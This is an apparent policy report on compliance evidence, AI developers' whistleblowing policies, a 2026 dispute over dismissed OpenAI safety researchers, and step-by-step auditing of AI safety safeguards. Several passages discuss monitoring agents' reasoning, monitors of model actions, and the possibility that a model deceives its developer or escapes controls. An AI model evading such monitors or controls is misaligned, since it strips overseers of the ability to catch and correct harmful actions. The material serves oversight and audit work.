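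The effect of enforcement is hard to isolate because officials and plaintiffs don't choose their targets at random, and an employer that has just come under review may already be under other pressure to change. The researchers thought programmes might have worked better in the 1970s, when regulators were more active, but found no evidence that they did. The benefit may come more from inspecting a particular company than from strict enforcement in general.

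Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev later applied a similar approach to harassment in *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (2019), using data from 805 companies over 32 years. Harassment is hard to count, partly because people may file more complaints when they trust the procedure. They measured the number of women managers instead, reasoning that women often leave their jobs after being harassed, so an effective programme should help a company keep them.

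Training that taught managers to spot trouble and intervene was followed by increases in women managers. Training for all employees, which lists forbidden behaviour and treats the men in the room as potential offenders, was followed by decreases. Grievance procedures were also followed by decreases, although results varied with how many women a company already had in management. Dobbin and Kalev connect this last decline to surveys in which people who used the procedures reported retaliation and little satisfaction.

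If they are right, the grievance procedures that the Supreme Court accepted in 1998 as evidence of reasonable care often left women worse off. The number of women managers is an indirect measure, since women leave management for many reasons, and a company might introduce a procedure because harassment there is already getting worse. Still, a useless procedure should on average have left that number unchanged. The decline suggests that a procedure can do harm when people are encouraged to use it and are then not protected from retaliation.

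### Testing hotlines by using them

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires listed American companies to give employees a way to report accounting concerns anonymously. A company that is prosecuted can also have its fine cut by as much as 95% if it has an effective compliance programme, of which a hotline is one part. Both rules give companies a reason to have a hotline, but the auditors who assess internal controls have not traditionally been responsible for checking that it works, and regulators have not usually checked either.

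For *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), a working paper published in 2020 as *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes sent nearly 250 firms four inquiries about possible misconduct (manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination). Each inquiry described a concern and asked the firm what to do. Outsiders rarely learn what happened to an ordinary allegation, but with this method they can see whether a firm answers and what it advises.

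Soltes found that one firm in five had at least one obstacle on its telephone, web or email channel. The twelve kinds of obstacle included disconnected phone lines, emails that bounced and links to the wrong page. Some made a channel unusable, though a determined employee at a firm with a disconnected phone line might still have got through by email. These faults are a very simple form of policy–practice decoupling, and each firm could have discovered its own by testing its channels.

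Once an inquiry arrived, more than 90% of firms responded promptly. They answered questions about harassment and discrimination as readily as questions about financial misconduct, even though Sarbanes-Oxley covers only accounting and auditing. Soltes concludes that critics overstate how often firms ignore allegations. His result is good evidence against the view that hotlines generally exist only for appearances.

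Most firms asked for more detail before giving advice. But on the bribery inquiry, firms that Soltes's model predicted to have weak internal controls told the inquirer it was acceptable to go ahead without asking for more information. Another 13% of firms openly discouraged anonymous reports, for example by encouraging callers to identify themselves. Firms with predicted control weaknesses or several recent regulatory violations were more likely to do this. A firm may have honest reasons to want a name, since investigators can resolve a complaint faster if they can ask questions, but anonymity makes frightened employees more willing to report.

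Soltes's method is stronger than a study of company records in one respect, because he knew exactly what he had sent and could count how many firms dealt with it. But the method reveals little about what happens after a firm replies, and it could not detect retaliation, because the person behind the inquiries had no job at the firm to lose.

A company can run a responsive hotline and still fail to investigate the reports properly. Soltes cites an account by an audit manager at ADT, a home security company whose ethics line received more than 100 fraud allegations a year. Before 2014, nobody adequately investigated these allegations, and the people who looked at them did not talk to other departments. Staff later found that more than seven calls over two years had concerned a single theft scheme. The scheme cost ADT more than $100,000, and a proper response to the first call might have limited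 the loss to $7,000.

### What a large number of reports means

If a compliance officer receives twice as many reports as last year, misconduct may be spreading or staff may have begun to trust the system. The officer cannot tell which from the number of reports alone. Suppose that one firm has 100 incidents of misconduct and its employees report 60% of them, while another has 200 incidents and its employees report 20%. The second firm has twice as much misconduct but receives only 40 reports, compared with 60 at the first. A board that judged conduct by the number of reports would wrongly conclude that the second firm had less misconduct.

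Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, examined nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American firms. The reports came from NAVEX Global, which supplies reporting systems, and the data on government fines came from the research group Good Jobs First. Firms with more reports tended to face fewer material lawsuits and smaller government fines later, which suggests that heavy use of a reporting system is more often a sign of health than of trouble.

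It's less clear that the reports caused the better outcomes. Well-run firms may both encourage people to speak up and break fewer laws. The data came only from firms that already had a reporting system, so they allow a comparison between systems that employees used more and those they used less. This comparison does not show what would happen if a firm without a system introduced one.

Lawsuits and fines also record only the misconduct that someone outside the firm pursued. A firm that learns of a problem early may stop it, as regulators hope, or it may settle quietly with the victim. Either response could reduce the number of lawsuits, but only stopping the problem protects other people from it.

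Some independent evidence suggests that reports help firms act sooner. Soltes cites figures from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners showing that tips led to the detection of nearly 40% of fraud cases. Frauds detected through tips had lasted a median of 17 months, compared with 24 months for those found by external auditors and 36 months for those found by law enforcement. This comparison may somewhat overstate how much tips help, because frauds that colleagues can see may be easier to catch than those found by the police.

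### When industrial plants kept their promises

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined when a formal commitment to self-regulation led to better compliance. They compared commitments with later conduct at American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, using data from 1993 to 2003.

Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. A plant that signs up to escape a particular penalty may get what it wanted as soon as it signs, so it has less reason to follow through than a plant that volunteers and knows inspectors will visit anyway.

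Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Short and Toffel see this as a serious limit on using self-regulation to reform struggling organizations. They conclude that self-regulation can draw on a company's willingness to obey the law but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations.

Air pollution suits this kind of research better than discrimination does, because the law sets many pollution requirements in technical terms that an inspector can check. But selection affects this study too, because plants chose whether to commit, and regulators watch some plants more closely than others for reasons that may also influence how those plants behave.

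### The conditions, and how well the evidence supports them

None of these studies randomly assigned compliance structures to companies. Confidence that a condition matters therefore depends on whether results agree across different methods and industries, and on whether an obvious alternative explanation remains.

| Condition for a real effect | Support | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A named person or committee answers for results and has authority | Fairly strong | Employers chose when to appoint someone, perhaps as other things changed |
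| An outside authority inspects the particular company | Fairly strong, with similar findings in employment and air pollution | Regulators choose whom to inspect |
| The company measures outcomes against a goal | Moderate | Plans that set goals usually also made someone responsible |
| Someone tests the reporting channel by using it | Strong as a way to find faults, untested as a way to reduce misconduct | A working channel may lead to a poor investigation |
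| Employees use the channel | Moderate | Better-run firms may attract more reports and break fewer laws |
| The company already has a good compliance record | Moderate | A poor record may stand in for other weaknesses, such as a lack of money |

The employment data cannot show how well responsibility or measurement would have worked alone, because affirmative action officers had both figures to report and the duty to report them. Jonathan Leonard's study of 3,091 federal contractors, summarized by Kalev and colleagues, found that employers' hiring goals had positive effects even though virtually no employer met them. The goals may have worked by giving someone a reason to look at the numbers each year.

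AI developers can easily meet the condition on responsibility by naming an officer and giving that person authority. Measuring outcomes is harder because catastrophes are too rare to count. Developers can instead track how many models staff used before a required review, or what share of planted attacks their monitors caught. These measures can show that a control has failed, but not whether a working control reduces the risk of catastrophe.

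The findings on past compliance give reason to doubt that internal structures will reform a careless company. Plants with bad records kept fewer of their promises, and firms with more violations were more willing to discourage anonymous reports. A regulator who relaxes inspections because a company has set up a compliance unit therefore takes the greatest risk with companies that already had the worst records.

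## How AI developers handle safety concerns raised by their own staff

An AI developer's employees may know that it has broken its own safety rules long before an auditor or regulator does. Large developers have set up internal channels for such concerns, and California now requires them. OpenAI, which has published the most detailed policy, promises to investigate credible reports of misconduct, but for safety concerns it only reviews whether the right people made the decision in question with enough information. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, they warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak up.

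### From exit agreements to published policies

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an article that argues for stronger legal protection.

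That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter on the "right to warn" about advanced AI. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

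VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* lists the letter's four requests. The letter asks companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to let staff criticize them publicly as long as trade secrets stay protected. It also asks them to create an anonymous, verifiable way for staff to reach the board, regulators and independent organizations, and not to retaliate against employees who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

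Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that OpenAI replied to the signatories' requests by saying it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee. The hotline, which OpenAI had introduced two months earlier, let staff reach the company anonymously, but the signatories had also asked for a way to reach people outside it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reported that in July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could have penalized workers for taking concerns to federal regulators.

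OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* questioned how much of the document was public relations, given the row that preceded it. In January 2026, OpenAI issued a longer version that describes most of what happens to a report, so readers can check that suspicion against the text.

### Two routes through OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's current *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It divides their reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns, and treats the two very differently.

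| Step | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Where to report | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or the anonymous Integrity Line | Ordinary working discussions where possible, otherwise Compliance or the Integrity Line |
| Who looks into it | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance, with subject-matter experts |
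| What they ask | Did someone break the law or a company policy? | Are the right people deciding, with sufficient information? |
| Who decides | The investigator reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline | Compliance closes the matter or passes it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |
| What the reporter hears | An acknowledgement, normally within 2 business days, and an update within 30 days | Notice that the review has ended, with no deadline |
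| Later check for retaliation | Possible after 30 to 45 days, for certain types of concern | None specified |
| Appeal | None specified | None specified |

OpenAI states that the review of a safety concern is not "a formal investigation in nature". It therefore matters whether a report is first classified as a safety concern or as misconduct, and the policy's examples leave this unclear. "Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" is listed as a safety concern, but "intentional violations" of the company's AI safety policies count as misconduct.

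Suppose an engineer discovers that her colleagues began using a new model before its safety review. If her manager skipped the review on purpose, she has seen misconduct, and OpenAI should gather documents and interview people. If he forgot, and the lapse broke no law, she has a safety concern. She probably cannot tell whether he skipped it on purpose. An investigation could settle that, but OpenAI promises one only for reports it has already classed as credible allegations of misconduct.

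A review of a safety concern can also end without deciding whether the concern was justified. Compliance may conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision made "with appropriate stakeholder involvement". An engineer who thinks a safeguard is too weak would then know that senior people had considered the question, but not whether they were right. Similarly, the personnel officers Edelman studied treated discrimination complaints as communication problems.

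OpenAI has a reasonable case for handling some concerns this way, because specialists disagree in good faith about how dangerous a model is, and a compliance officer can't settle the dispute by interviewing them. But this argument does not apply to breaches of the framework. Whether a required review took place, for example, is a question of fact that a compliance unit can answer.

OpenAI's policy prohibits retaliation against employees who use either route. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion and subtler treatment such as isolating someone who spoke up. Anyone who retaliates may lose their job, but OpenAI does not say what it would do for the victim, such as restoring their position or pay. In practice, the nearest thing to an appeal for an employee who is unhappy with the result is to go to a government body, which they can do without telling OpenAI. The policy names the California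 Attorney General's hotline as one option.

OpenAI's Compliance team tracks every safety concern, so the company should know how many it receives and how each one is resolved. The policy does not commit OpenAI to publishing those figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the team escalates most concerns or closes most of them. The policy also does not specify who the head of Compliance reports to.

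### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published

OpenAI still discloses more than its rivals. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for companies to publish such policies, judged the new version of OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive at any frontier developer.

In November 2025, Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, that its whistleblowing policy was not public, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reported that Anthropic published the part covering breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy a month later. The published part explains how people who work for Anthropic can report a suspected breach and prohibits retaliation against them.

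The part that Anthropic has published is narrower than OpenAI's policy in one respect. It gives employees a procedure for reporting violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. That procedure does not obviously cover adequacy concerns, where an employee thinks that the company is following the policy but that the policy is too weak, or concerns about a danger that the policy never mentions.

Anthropic has published a summary of how its staff can raise safety concerns. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) describes three main channels with confidentiality protections. Anthropic gave the institute more detail in a survey, including which people the policy covers and how it protects those who report outside the company. Employees can learn from a summary where to take a concern, but outsiders need the full procedure to check who investigates it, who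 decides the outcome and whether that decision can be appealed.

Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own when the Future of Life Institute assessed it. Its staff could use the reporting channels in Google's general Code of Conduct, which also forbids retaliation. No steps specific to AI safety were public, so outsiders could not learn who would assess a warning about a dangerous model or whether it would reach a director. The institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) also noted repeated conflicts between Google's management and employees who raised ethical or scientific objections.

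Keeping these policies secret affects the people they are meant to protect. AIWI claims to have evidence that many employees of AI companies do not know, understand or trust their employer's policy. AIWI is a campaigning group with an interest in that finding, but its reasoning is sound. People considering a job at a developer, or seeking legal advice before speaking up, can't examine a policy that only current staff can open.

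### Whom California's SB 53 protects

A company can rewrite its own policy, but it can't opt out of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The act's whistleblower provisions apply to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under California's *Labor Code section 1107*, these incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control over a model resulting in death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

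These provisions clearly protect a researcher who tests models for dangerous capabilities, but probably not a recruiter who comes across an alarming email, even though the email would be just as informative. They do not protect contractors, because legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

California Legislature's *SB 53* forbids a developer to block or punish a disclosure if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that it reveals either of two things. One is a violation of the Act. The other is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk. The employee may take the information to:

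- the state Attorney General
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem

Journalists and outside safety evaluators are not on the list. The danger must also be catastrophic, a threshold that Sayidali and colleagues put at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If an employee warned that she expected a model to help criminals disable a single hospital's computers, her warning might fall short of that threshold. She would then have to show that she had reason to believe the company was violating the Act.

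Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. To use it, an employee needs only a good-faith belief in the danger or violation, a lower standard than reasonable cause. The developer must update the employee monthly on the investigation and any action taken, and give its officers and directors quarterly summaries of disclosures and responses, according to the National Law Review. It must also send staff a written reminder of their rights each year.

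These SB 53 duties fill two gaps in OpenAI's published policy, which sets no deadline for reviewing a safety concern and lets Compliance decide whether to tell the board. A covered employee who uses the channel can expect an update within a month, and directors learn of her report even if Compliance thinks it trivial. However, the directors still depend on how the company's staff summarize the report. A director who reads that "one concern about evaluation timing" has been resolved would have to ask for the file to learn that employees had used a model before anyone tested it.

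An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the developer may have to pay her lawyer if she wins. That makes a claim more affordable for one person facing a large company, but she still has to prove why the company acted against her.

### European law and the federal bills

The European Union protects more kinds of people than California does. Its whistleblower directive, as OpenAI summarizes it in an appendix to its policy, extends protection to former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and board members. They can report potential breaches of EU law internally or to the competent national or EU authority.

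The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who go to the press only in limited circumstances. They may qualify if the company or authority took no appropriate action in time, if they reasonably believe the public faces an imminent danger, or if they have reason to fear that an authority would expose them to retaliation or that someone would destroy the evidence. The directive covers a broad range of people, but it centres on breaches of law, so it less easily covers those who report a danger that breaks no European rule.

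The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one has broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face breach to illustrate the gap in current law. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen the breach and warned a government body, it is unclear whether the law would have protected her.

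Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years. If such a law overrode SB 53's whistleblower provisions without replacing them, employees in California would lose those protections. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and any bill that has not passed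 when the new Congress meets in January must be reintroduced.

### How OpenAI came to dismiss three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, over their handling of confidential information. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, while it investigated the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Wang was a programme manager.

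Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the newspaper's fullest account of what came before. Balesni and Korbak had long argued that developers should preserve the written reasoning that current models produce as they work, because people can read it for signs of misbehaviour. In August Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would hide this reasoning. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he had permission to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, and removed company secrets before sharing it.

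On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings at the same time.

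### What each side says

Each of the three reports a different explanation from OpenAI.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave him no details |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
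| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The company told NPR that the three dismissed employees had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information or the incidents.

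OpenAI has qualified two of the reported reasons for the dismissals. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself. If so, the company must object to something else Wang did, but it has not said what.

The researchers say OpenAI's stated reasons for firing them were a pretext. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

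On 8 October, safety researchers fired by OpenAI published a letter to the company's safety leadership. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with other safety organizations. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that they wrote that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak".

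An OpenAI research leader told staff in a memo that the company strongly agreed with these recommendations and does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The newsletter thezvi pointed out that OpenAI would have expressed agreement whether or not it meant it, but acknowledged that the company might have legal and ethical reasons for keeping the details private.

The letter's request for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organizations is more testable. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* doesn't settle this. It lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties and the unauthorized use of "alternative communication channels" as misconduct. It protects reports to outside authorities, but defines those authorities as government bodies. An employee whose job is to help an outside evaluator can't tell from the policy which conversations could count as misconduct.

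SB 53 has the same gap. Even if the three were covered employees, which is less certain for a programme manager than for a researcher, the Act does not protect disclosures to METR or Greenblatt. Balesni's conversation with a senior executive might qualify, but he would need reasonable cause to believe that he was revealing a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger. A general warning about future model designs may not be specific enough.

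### What an independent finding would need

The public evidence does not establish whether confidential information left OpenAI, who gave The Information its story, or whether the researchers' safety work influenced the decision to dismiss them. It also does not show how many employees are afraid to raise concerns. Korbak says colleagues have told him they are, but he is a party to the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of the staff. The fear would be understandable even if OpenAI's account were accurate, because employees who do not know what the three researchers did cannot be sure of avoiding it.

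Earlier disputes at OpenAI justify asking for evidence, but they are contested and do not settle the question. In April 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* recounts. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies.

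An investigator would first need to establish whether the researchers broke a rule. The investigator would need the policies in force at the time, any permission OpenAI gave Balesni or Korbak to talk to outsiders, and any surviving messages. Korbak's exchanges with Greenblatt on the company's Slack should still exist. The disappearing Signal messages may be gone, so the investigator might have to rely on testimony from the people who wrote them.

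A proven breach would not rule out retaliation, since an employer can use a real violation as an excuse to remove someone it already wanted gone. The investigator would need to know who made the decision, when, and what they knew about the researchers' objections. The most useful evidence might be how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same thing. The company's explanation would look weak if dozens of employees discussed work on Signal and only three outspoken safety researchers lost their jobs, and much stronger if OpenAI had dismissed people with no history of dissent for the same conduct.

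OpenAI's Compliance team could not credibly conduct this inquiry alone, because it is one of the teams that investigate misconduct under the company's policy and would have to judge the security investigators it works alongside on such cases. The board could appoint an outside investigator with access to the security team's file and permission to publish the conclusions, or a court could order OpenAI to produce the file if one of the three researchers sued. OpenAI could also give the researchers the specific allegations in writing, as Balesni has publicly invited it to do.

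## How an internal audit of a safety process works, step by step

Internal auditors choose a safety process, write down what would count as a breach, and collect the evidence themselves. Unlike a complaints channel, an audit doesn't depend on an employee deciding to come forward. Companies have refined this procedure since the 1930s. Listed companies, financial firms and public bodies now use it routinely, according to Gomez and colleagues, who worked out how an AI developer could apply it.

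### From a charter to a plan of work

An audit team gets its authority from a charter, which sets out what the team may examine and to whom it answers. Plante Moran (2024), an accounting firm, advises that the board approve the charter, with input from executives, as well as the risk assessment and the budget. The head of internal audit may report to an executive on administrative matters. Control of the budget matters as much as the reporting line to the board, because an executive who can cut the budget partway through an unwelcome audit could stop it without having the power to forbid it.

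The auditors then list what could go wrong, usually ranking each risk by likelihood and impact. In an invented example from Gomez and colleagues, the risk that outsiders use a model for a catastrophic cyberattack scores 15, as does the risk that a foreign state steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The risk that a capability test misses a real danger scores 10, and the risk that staff misuse an unreleased model scores 8.

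For each serious risk, the auditors trace the steps that lead to harm and mark the points where a control should interrupt them. For a cyberattack, those points include the capability test before release, the classifier that blocks dangerous answers, user monitoring, incident response and the decision to release the model. The auditors add each point to a list of everything the team could audit, called the audit universe.

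In its yearly plan, the audit team picks processes from this list, starting where the most risk remains after existing controls. Gomez and colleagues' sample plan allots 100 days to cyber capability testing, 100 to the classifiers and 80 to incident response. At that rate, a small team will leave most of the list for later years, and it will never audit a process missing from the list.

### What to cover, who does it, how often, and what they may see

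Gomez and colleagues set out four design choices for an AI developer, including whether to audit the models, the systems around them or the people who make decisions about them.

Audits of a model examine the danger most directly, for example by checking whether a capability test reflects what the model can do. But they need scarce specialists, can delay a release, and go out of date quickly as people discover new ways around the model's safeguards.

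Audits of the surrounding systems cover access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. Ordinary IT auditors have many of the skills needed, and the findings stay valid longer than findings about models because infrastructure changes more slowly. Such an audit can establish that staff would notice if someone tricked a model into ignoring its safeguards, but not how often the trick works.

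Audits of governance examine who makes decisions and what they know when they do. These audits are cheap and disrupt few people, but a company can pass one because its paperwork is in order while its technical controls are failing. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. An audit that combines all three layers would be more likely to catch this kind of mismatch, but it would also have the highest total cost.

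The developer must also decide whether its own employees or an outside firm will do the audit. Employees know the systems, can follow a problem from one year to the next, and can keep sensitive data in-house, though outsiders may feel that the company is auditing itself. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows less about the developer, needs access to sensitive material, and may also want to sell the developer consulting or software. The British bank Monzo began in 2018 with fully outsourced auditors, later combined them with its own, and by 2024 did most of the work in-house.

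Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in specialists as needed. The head can keep the most sensitive files in-house and let the specialists work from answers to detailed questions, but the specialists then depend on the accuracy of those answers.

Revising the audit plan is easy because it mainly takes the head of audit's time. Professional standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends a quarterly review. Repeating an audit takes far more work, since engineers have to give interviews and find records. Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major model releases are roughly 110 days apart, so a developer could release three major models between annual audits.

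Quarterly audits would be reserved for the fastest-changing risks and the aftermath of serious incidents. A rapid review can examine an unexpected problem within six to eight weeks, but its findings are less certain. Software can also check some controls continuously, but someone must audit that software.

The choice about access limits what the auditors can conclude. The table applies it to a rule that staff must monitor a model's actions.

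| Information the auditors see | The most they could conclude | Risk of giving access |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and organization charts | The company intended to monitor the model | Low |
| Procedures and system documentation | The monitor would meet the rule if it worked as described | An attacker who obtained the documents could plan around the monitor |
| Interviews and incident records | Staff respond to alerts, or have found ways around them | A leak would expose weaknesses and candid messages |
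| Logs, settings and test results | The monitor was running and caught what it should | Highest, especially if access extends to model weights |

Developers can give auditors partial access by letting them inspect technical files in a clean room, a sealed computing environment from which they can't copy anything, or query a system a limited number of times. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, examined the internal reasoning of two OpenAI models under limits of this kind. Auditors who still can't see enough should say that they offer only limited assurance, because the stronger phrase "reasonable assurance" means that they had sufficient evidence for their conclusion.

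### Turning a safety rule into a test

These choices matter in an audit of, for example, the rule that no model rated High in cyber is used internally at scale without named safeguards. The rule paraphrases a requirement in the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, OpenAI rates a model High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Before "large-scale internal deployment" of such a model, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment, which here means harmful actions that the model takes of its own accord.

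A dispute in 2026 shows why auditors have to settle the criteria before they open the files. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It called this a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but couldn't rule it out. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then said that OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread its framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI says a model needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

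The text gives each side some support. The list of required safeguards contains no condition about autonomy, which favours the Midas Project. But the risk description beside it says that a model could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. An auditor who chose between the readings after seeing the records could report either a breach or full compliance. Doubts about the safeguard have continued since that model. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented it.

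The framework also sets no number of users or tasks at which internal use becomes large-scale. Its appendix lists possible safeguards, but they are not meant as a definitive checklist. The Safeguards Report, which OpenAI prepares for a deployment, gives the auditor firmer criteria. It should match each way severe harm could happen with a safeguard and detail how well that safeguard works. OpenAI also commits to choosing a measure of effectiveness for each safeguard and a threshold it must reach.

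An auditor can check that a threshold exists and that the safeguard met it, but not whether the threshold was high enough. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally don't state a level of assurance. That objection belongs in an adequacy review. The criteria may also change when OpenAI finishes the framework rewrite it announced in August.

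Suppose another developer has the same rule, and its board settles the open points in writing before the audit. Models rated High as a precaution count, whether or not they have long-range autonomy. Use is at scale once more than 100 employees, or more than 1,000 automated tasks a week, rely on the model. The named safeguards are those in the developer's Safeguards Report. Over the year, four models meet these conditions and carry out 40,000 logged tasks. These figures and the results that follow are invented.

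### The records and the test of design

The auditors would ask for:

- capability test results for every model, including those rated below High
- each Safeguards Report, with the dates of review and approval
- the log of tasks, showing the model, the team and the time
- monitoring records, with the alerts and what staff did about them
- the computing department's own records of which models ran on its machines
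- incident reports and staff concerns that touch on the rule

Auditors need the results for lower-rated models because the simplest way to avoid the safeguards is to rate a model just below High. An auditor at OpenAI should find records of much of the decision process, since the company commits to documenting what its Safety Advisory Group receives, what it decides and why. But a missing recommendation from the group would not prove a breach, because OpenAI's leaders can decide without one.

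Next, the auditors test the design by asking whether the safeguards would meet the rule if everyone operated them as described. There are only four models, so the auditors can read every Safeguards Report. Suppose each report names three safeguards that OpenAI's appendix gives as examples: an AI monitor that watches the model's actions, human approval for any action the monitor flags, and a record of actions that nobody can edit. The auditors follow one task from start to finish to see where each safeguard applies. If they find that any engineer can switch off the monitor without permission, the design has failed, and they can report this without drawing a sample.

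### How many cases to check

In the test of operation, the auditors check whether the safeguards worked when staff used the models. They draw tasks at random from the log and trace each one through the records. They check that the company had approved safeguards for that version of the model, that the monitor was on, and that someone dealt with any alert before the action went ahead.

Suppose a share *p* of the logged tasks break the rule. The chance that *n* random tasks include no breach is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 5% of tasks break the rule, a sample of 60 misses every breach with probability 0.95^60, or about 5%. If only 1% do, the chance of missing them all is 0.99^60, or about 55%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the auditors need to sample ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 tasks, which rounds up to 299.

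| Share of tasks that break the rule | Chance that 60 cases miss every breach | Cases needed to bring that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 29 |
| 5% | 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 30% | 149 |
| 1% | 55% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 74% | 598 |

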